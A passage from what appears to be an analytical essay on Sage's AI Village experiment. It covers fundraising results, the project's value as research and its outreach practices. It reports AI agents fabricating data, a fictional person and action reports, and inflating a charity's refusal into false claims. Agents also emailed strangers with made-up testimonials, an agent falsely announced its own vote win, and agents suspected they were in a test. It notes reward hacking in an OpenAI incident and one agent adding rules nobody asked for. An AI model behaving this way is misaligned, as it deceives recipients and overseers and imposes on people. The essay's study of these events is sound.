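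The agents were clearly more able, and built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video. Yet they raised far less money, which suggests that viewers had mattered more in 2025 as donors than as helpers. If viewers had mattered chiefly because they got agents unstuck, agents that no longer needed this help should have raised at least as much as before.

The messages on the donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, fit this explanation. One donor called the agents precious, another wrote them a poem, and a third said that anything that thinks is a brother. One gift came jointly from a person and their Claude agent. These donors seem to have cared at least as much about the agents as about the charity.

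But too much else had changed for the comparison to isolate the effect of the chat. The agents had just spent a week talking to AI agents outside the Village, and they went on to aim most of their promotion at other AIs, which were unlikely to donate. A viewer in the chat might have questioned this poor choice of audience. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. On Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds of followers the year before, GPT-5.4 barely reached ten.

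The agents were also aiming too low for part of the campaign because they had mistaken $232, a figure on an old page, for the whole 2025 total. According to the AI-written summary on AI Digest, they had about $300 and were celebrating having beaten that total when Binksmith corrected them on 14 April. A bug in Sage's new approval system for contacting strangers also lost all of that day's requests. A different charity and donation site may also have made some difference.

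One supporter, who used the name Minuteandone, still helped the agents by following the campaign closely and sending advice from outside the chat. GPT-5.4 had assumed that it couldn't open a YouTube channel until the supporter told it that it could. Minuteandone also reported broken links, suggested that the agents make a game, and complained that a tool for generating thank-you letters felt dishonest because the agents hadn't written the letters themselves. The agents made fixes each time.

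The donor figures also give reason for caution about Sage's explanation. The number of donors fell by about a third, and the average donation by more than half. A smaller or less excited audience would explain fewer donors, but it's less obvious why those who did give would give so much less. With so few people involved, two or three generous donors in 2025 could account for much of the gap. Sage can't repeat the comparison under the same conditions because, as Tekofsky points out, the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened.

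## What the Village can show, and the objections to running it

Sage presents the Village mainly as a way of explaining AI, but some of its early backers valued it more as research. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo calls it a "qualitative benchmark" of what agents can do in the real world and how they tend to behave. Most benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score. Kokotajlo had in mind something like a chart of the pictures that successive versions of the image generator Midjourney made from the same prompt. The chart lets anyone see how much the pictures have improved, which would be hard to convey with scores or revenue figures.

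He also describes the Village as a kind of anti-benchmark, because nobody breaks the problem down for the agents. A benchmark's author decides what the task is and what counts as finishing it, but an agent told to raise money for charity has to decide both itself and find a project within its abilities. In mid-2025 the agents were bad at this, and Kokotajlo thought most of their plans failed because they didn't know their own limits. The Village also lets agents recruit people, which most benchmarks don't, and he hoped long runs would reveal abilities that nobody had thought to test.

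Joel Becker, the Manifund donor who earmarked his money for the Village, commented on AI Digest's application that it was crazy that AIs were close to mastering almost every hard technical benchmark yet couldn't "pull off basic experiments". He saw the Village as one of the most interesting "science (not comms!!!)" projects in AI, and suspected that other funders, and perhaps Sage itself, were too unambitious because they saw it as communication. But he didn't think it was doing a great job as science yet, because the effective sample size was tiny and he didn't know how far to trust the setup to elicit what the models could do.

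### What a single run can establish

Sage's closest equivalent to the Midjourney chart is a set of comparisons in its review of 2025. Tekofsky reports that Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament and built 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8 matches and built 8 exhibits. These comparisons are fairly good because both models were working on the same goal at the same time. But the Midjourney chart keeps the prompt fixed, and anyone can generate more pictures to see whether the first ones were typical. The Village has only one instance of each model, with one memory. If Gemini 2.5 Pro blames the system for its misclicks, that may be a trait of the model or the result of unlucky notes it made early on.

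Sage has sometimes got round this by giving a model an empty memory. It suspected that o3 was inventing placeholder data and that rewrites of its memory then left out the fact that the data was fake. According to Tekofsky's November 2025 post for AI Village, *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an o3 with a fresh memory made up a name and password when it got stuck opening a Twitter account. Asked for a personal website, it invented a whole person called Alex Doe. None of the other models had this habit. A few tests like these are probably better evidence about o3 than months of watching the original agent, because old notes can't have caused the result.

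Each agent's results also depend partly on the other agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers, and all of them lost days to o3's imaginary mailing list.

The scaffold also limits the results, because Sage uses the same general tools for every goal, and software written for a particular task would usually do better. Binksmith gives the example of Pokémon, where developers have built tools that describe the game to the model so that it doesn't have to rely on its weak image recognition. Models do much better with such help, but it's then hard to say how much of the problem the programmer solved. Reliance on screens lowers the results too. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate trial of office work in which agents could handle tasks 40 to 100 times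 longer in text than on a visual interface.

For these reasons Tekofsky calls the events of the Village existence proofs. An existence proof shows that something can happen, but not how often or why. For example, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment, which proves that agents can recruit people. A failure doesn't prove that an agent is unable to do a task. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried for two weeks to list a product and failed, but it might have managed with a fresh memory or a text interface.

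A single success doesn't show that one agent is better than another, although Tekofsky's review offers some rankings. It concludes that Claude agents led on nearly every goal, and cites the merchandise contest, in which Claude Opus 4 made a profit of $126 and its competitors made around $40 each. Sage ran that contest only once, and a few more orders from fans could have changed the result. Kapoor and colleagues warn that in evaluations of this kind, results can vary more between runs than between agents. Habits that recur across many goals, such as the weeks o3 and GPT-5 spent on spreadsheets, are better evidence, though an agent's memory can also carry a habit from one goal to the next.

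By late 2025 the agents more often assumed that they were in training or being tested. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that it was 31 December 2025 "in this simulation". This matters little for judging ability, because an agent that builds a working website has shown that it can, whatever it believed. It matters more for Kokotajlo's other question, how agents tend to behave, because a model that thinks it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere.

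### Checks on the setup

Sage has tried to address Becker's doubt about elicitation by adding a second Claude Opus 4.5 to the Village and running it in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. Binksmith writes that Sage didn't notice a major difference between the two over four months. He concludes that the Village scaffold is unlikely to be holding models back much compared with the best general-purpose alternatives.

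This is useful evidence, but it rests on an impression of one agent in each scaffold. Such an impression would probably have revealed a very large gap but could easily have missed a moderate one. It is also weak evidence about the models of early 2025, which struggled far more with screens. Kokotajlo remained worried, and wrote in a later comment that the Village might be systematically underestimating AI because the scaffold might be poor, the models hadn't been trained in it, and the agents kept getting in each other's way.

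The single-agent runs are relevant to the last of these worries. If one agent does about as well as the whole group, the others must mostly be duplicating its work or getting in its way, and the group's output is a poor guide to what its members could do separately.

### Sixty-four fabrications

In the November post, Tekofsky wrote that Sage had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without noticing a "smoking gun", meaning a case where an agent states in its reasoning that it intends to lie and then does so. Sage later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 such cases. Tekofsky reports that in these cases an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then reported a fake web address or an action it had never taken.

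The count shows that the behaviour occurs, and that people who watch the agents every day can miss rare behaviour. It works out to about one in 1,700 summaries, but this isn't a rate of lying, because many of the 109,000 summaries presumably cover routine clicks, where there was nothing to lie about. The summaries may also leave out parts of the reasoning, and a model can mislead people without first writing down that it means to.

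The agents' attempt to reduce global poverty shows how much such a count can miss. They built a tool to help people find out which benefits they were eligible for, and offered it to Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, which declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails. Kozobarich quotes the claim in one of them that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

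Sage found no intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1 apparently never noticed the conflict between its own accurate note of the rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof, though its memory contained both. So a long run of serious falsehoods was probably not counted among the 64. Whether the agents meant to lie would have made little difference to someone receiving the emails.

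### How other researchers class and use the Village

Kapoor and colleagues use the term open-world evaluations for long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers assess by reading closely what the agent did. They consider these a complement to benchmarks and include the Village among the ten examples they survey. They classify the human role in the Village as "Setup-only", meaning that people prepare the environment and then leave the agents to work on their own.

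That label fits the word games and the Substack newsletter that the survey lists as the Village's achievements, because the agents made those after the chat had closed. It doesn't fit the earlier months, when any viewer could give the agents advice. The paper's longer description also mentions the charity fundraising and the in-person events, and people helped a great deal with the first fundraiser and the first event. Even later, Sage was sending up to four steering messages a week. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in, because headline results can otherwise exaggerate an agent's autonomy. Tekofsky co-wrote the paper, so the label probably describes the Village as it had become by 2026. Sage has since opened a side Village of 11 agents to the public, which should make it easier to keep outside help separate from the main runs.

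The paper also recommends publishing logs, which the Village does unusually well. In June 2026 Sage opened its dataset to researchers. AI Digest requires them to agree not to train AI systems on the data without permission and not to try to identify the people in it. Sage has removed passwords and hidden some screenshots that contained personal information. The data still come from a single run, but outsiders can check Sage's account and look for things its small team missed.

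Little research based on the data has been published so far. According to AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*, the site's front page, Sage offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for exploring the data and has published a guest post that treats Gemini 2.5 Pro as a case study of compounding misalignment. MATS's *AI Village* describes a research stream, supervised by Tekofsky at an AI safety training programme, in which fellows can analyse the data or run their own version of the Village. One suggested experiment would compare single-model teams with mixed teams. Such a study could address the sample size problem, because the fellows could repeat the runs and change one thing at a time.

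Sage used an incident at OpenAI to argue that its observations of the Village had predictive value. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a report on the incident, which involved Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. About 1,200 instances of two OpenAI models had been running in a research cluster, and agents there had organised themselves into teams and drifted from their assigned tasks. In *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, Sage matches these events with earlier ones in the Village, where agents had also appointed themselves leaders, formed teams and got in one another's way. Sage admits that it chose the matches in hindsight.

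Village agents did not always behave like the agents in the OpenAI incident. OpenAI had mostly given its agents impossible tasks, and it considered the main cause of the incident to be reward hacking, which means getting a high score by unintended means. Village agents had also faced goals that Sage counts as impossible, such as reducing global poverty as much as they could, but they did not resort to desperate measures. Sage suspects this is because nobody rewards them for succeeding. If so, watching the Village could have given false reassurance about reward hacking. Predictions that Sage wrote down before such incidents would be a much better test of what the Village can show.

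### Objections to the public aim

Kokotajlo raised some of the objections to the Village himself, including that it would add to the hype about AI and help companies raise money. He wasn't too worried, since the companies already had plenty of hype and he thought public awareness was worth more. A commenter who advises the campaign group ControlAI disliked this reasoning, and argued that people could already watch AI improve through ChatGPT and Midjourney. If the aim was to support a pause in AI development, the commenter would give the money to campaigners directly, or at least ask them how much they would pay for a fun demonstration of agents. Kokotajlo replied that he expected to learn about as much from the Village over the next few years as from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. His case for the money therefore depended more on the science than on publicity, and Becker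 thought the science still needed work.

Kokotajlo was more concerned that the Village would show developers what to improve. He argued that the same was true of METR and other serious evaluators, whose work he thought was good on balance. He asked whether he should suppress information about AI instead. A commenter answered that sharing what is already known differs from building a test that companies can run repeatedly as they improve their models. Kokotajlo called this a fair point.

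The Village would currently make a poor training target because it is slow, its goals change every week or so, and it seldom produces a score. But the same traits also make it a weak measurement. Shorter, repeatable runs with clear results would answer Becker's complaint about sample size, and would also give developers a better training target.

Another worry is that people will find the agents' failures endearing. One commenter who had followed the Village for months lowered their opinion of it because viewers came to root for the agents and concluded they were "mostly harmless". Another thought that people who see only a snapshot, such as Claude lost among its Google Docs, may decide that agents are a dead end. Kokotajlo replied that he hadn't meant the project as a scary demo, and that if it made people expect slower progress, "maybe that's correct and valuable". This is a good answer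 only if the Village accurately shows what the models can do, and in the same comment he worried that the scaffold might hide that.

Sage could also choose less charming stories. When a reader asked it to highlight cheating and other darker behaviour, Binksmith pointed to cheating in a Wikipedia race and to o3's self-serving inventions. While the agents were planning the park event, viewers had urged them to vote on whether o3 should remain leader. When they asked for the result, o3 announced, without checking, that it had won. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3. But Binksmith said that most of the agents' behaviour had been cooperative and clumsy, so Sage reported that. It would be hard to fault him for this, since Sage wanted to inform people rather than alarm them.

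Finally, companies might make the Village redundant with their own demonstrations once agents work well. Kokotajlo agreed that if the agents were doing things that "could easily have been a tech demo", Sage was doing it wrong. He wanted the agents to make difficult ethical decisions, examine their own values and try to do good in the world. Some of Sage's 2026 goals have moved in this direction. Sage has had agents train their own leader and play a game in which secret saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into shared code.

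Companies sometimes publish unflattering experiments, as Anthropic did when it reported substantial losses from a small shop that Claude ran in its office. But a company has less reason to run its rivals' models alongside its own for a year.

### Reach and understanding

By 5 June 2025, AI Digest had about 15,000 mailing list subscribers. Its posts had received 1.6 million impressions on Twitter over the previous year, mostly since it launched the Village and an explainer on METR's work, and about a million views on Reddit. TechCrunch had covered the Village, and a YouTube video that featured it had 48,000 views. Besides the panel for congressional staff, the most promising sign of influence was a senior White House AI adviser following the account. Apart from the press coverage, the video and the panel, this evidence covers all of AI Digest's work, not just the Village.

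None of this evidence shows whether anyone understood AI better after following the Village. Sage does not appear to have published a survey or test of its viewers, and relies on anecdotes and on Tekofsky's impression of how newcomers react. It could test its own standard, that readers should become better at predicting AI, by asking visitors to forecast how agents would do on the next goal. It could then compare regular viewers with people who had never seen the site, using Fatebook, its forecasting tool, to score the forecasts.

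### Emails to people who never agreed to take part

Many of the people the agents wrote to had not chosen to be involved, unlike the viewers and the audience in Dolores Park. In two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and most of the messages contained falsehoods. The emails to journalists invited them to try a word puzzle. Claude Haiku 4.5 said that healthcare organisations across the country had adopted the puzzle, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

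On Christmas Day Sage asked the agents to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank Rob Pike, a programmer who helped create the Go language and the UTF-8 standard for encoding text. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) used transcripts on the Village website to work out what had happened. He reports that Claude found the address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of Pike's code changes on GitHub. It wrote the email over four computer sessions, then confirmed that it had gone out by checking that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. It doesn't seem to have asked whether Pike would want the email. Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

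Willison thought Sage's write-up of the earlier emails missed the point by concentrating on the agents' mistakes. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the real problem was letting them email strangers without human review. In his view, a human should still decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He also disliked the signature "Claude Opus 4.5", which had led some people to blame Anthropic for an experiment it had nothing to do with.

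Binksmith replied that the agents needed email so that Sage could see how well they handled real-world tasks, and that they hadn't emailed many people until recently. He thought the time wasted was probably minimal, but accepted that Sage should have acted sooner. Sage then changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited emails. It had published an account of the 300 emails on 21 November, five weeks before the change. That account treated the behaviour as a finding about honesty, though the emails also burdened the people who received them.

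Willison first thought Sage should have taken away the agents' accounts. He then realised that an agent with a browser could open a new account elsewhere, so Sage would have to give it instructions anyway.

Sage later added a tool for requesting approval. Before contacting a person or posting on a site meant for people, an agent must submit the recipient and the text, and Sage approves the message only if it should provide "substantial value" to the recipient. Agents need no approval to contact other AIs. Binksmith explains that the agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be, or didn't consider it at all. The tool largely meets Willison's demand for human review, provided that the agents use it. They are instructed to do so, but the tool does not physically block them from sending messages without approval.

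The restriction also changes what the Village measures. An agent that now leaves strangers alone may be following Sage's prompt more than its own judgement, and any success in reaching people depends partly on which messages Sage approves. Some agents have become more cautious than Sage asked them to be. By summer 2026 Luna, one of the GPT-5.6 models, had filled its memory with its own rules against bothering anyone, even though its goal was outreach to other AI agents.
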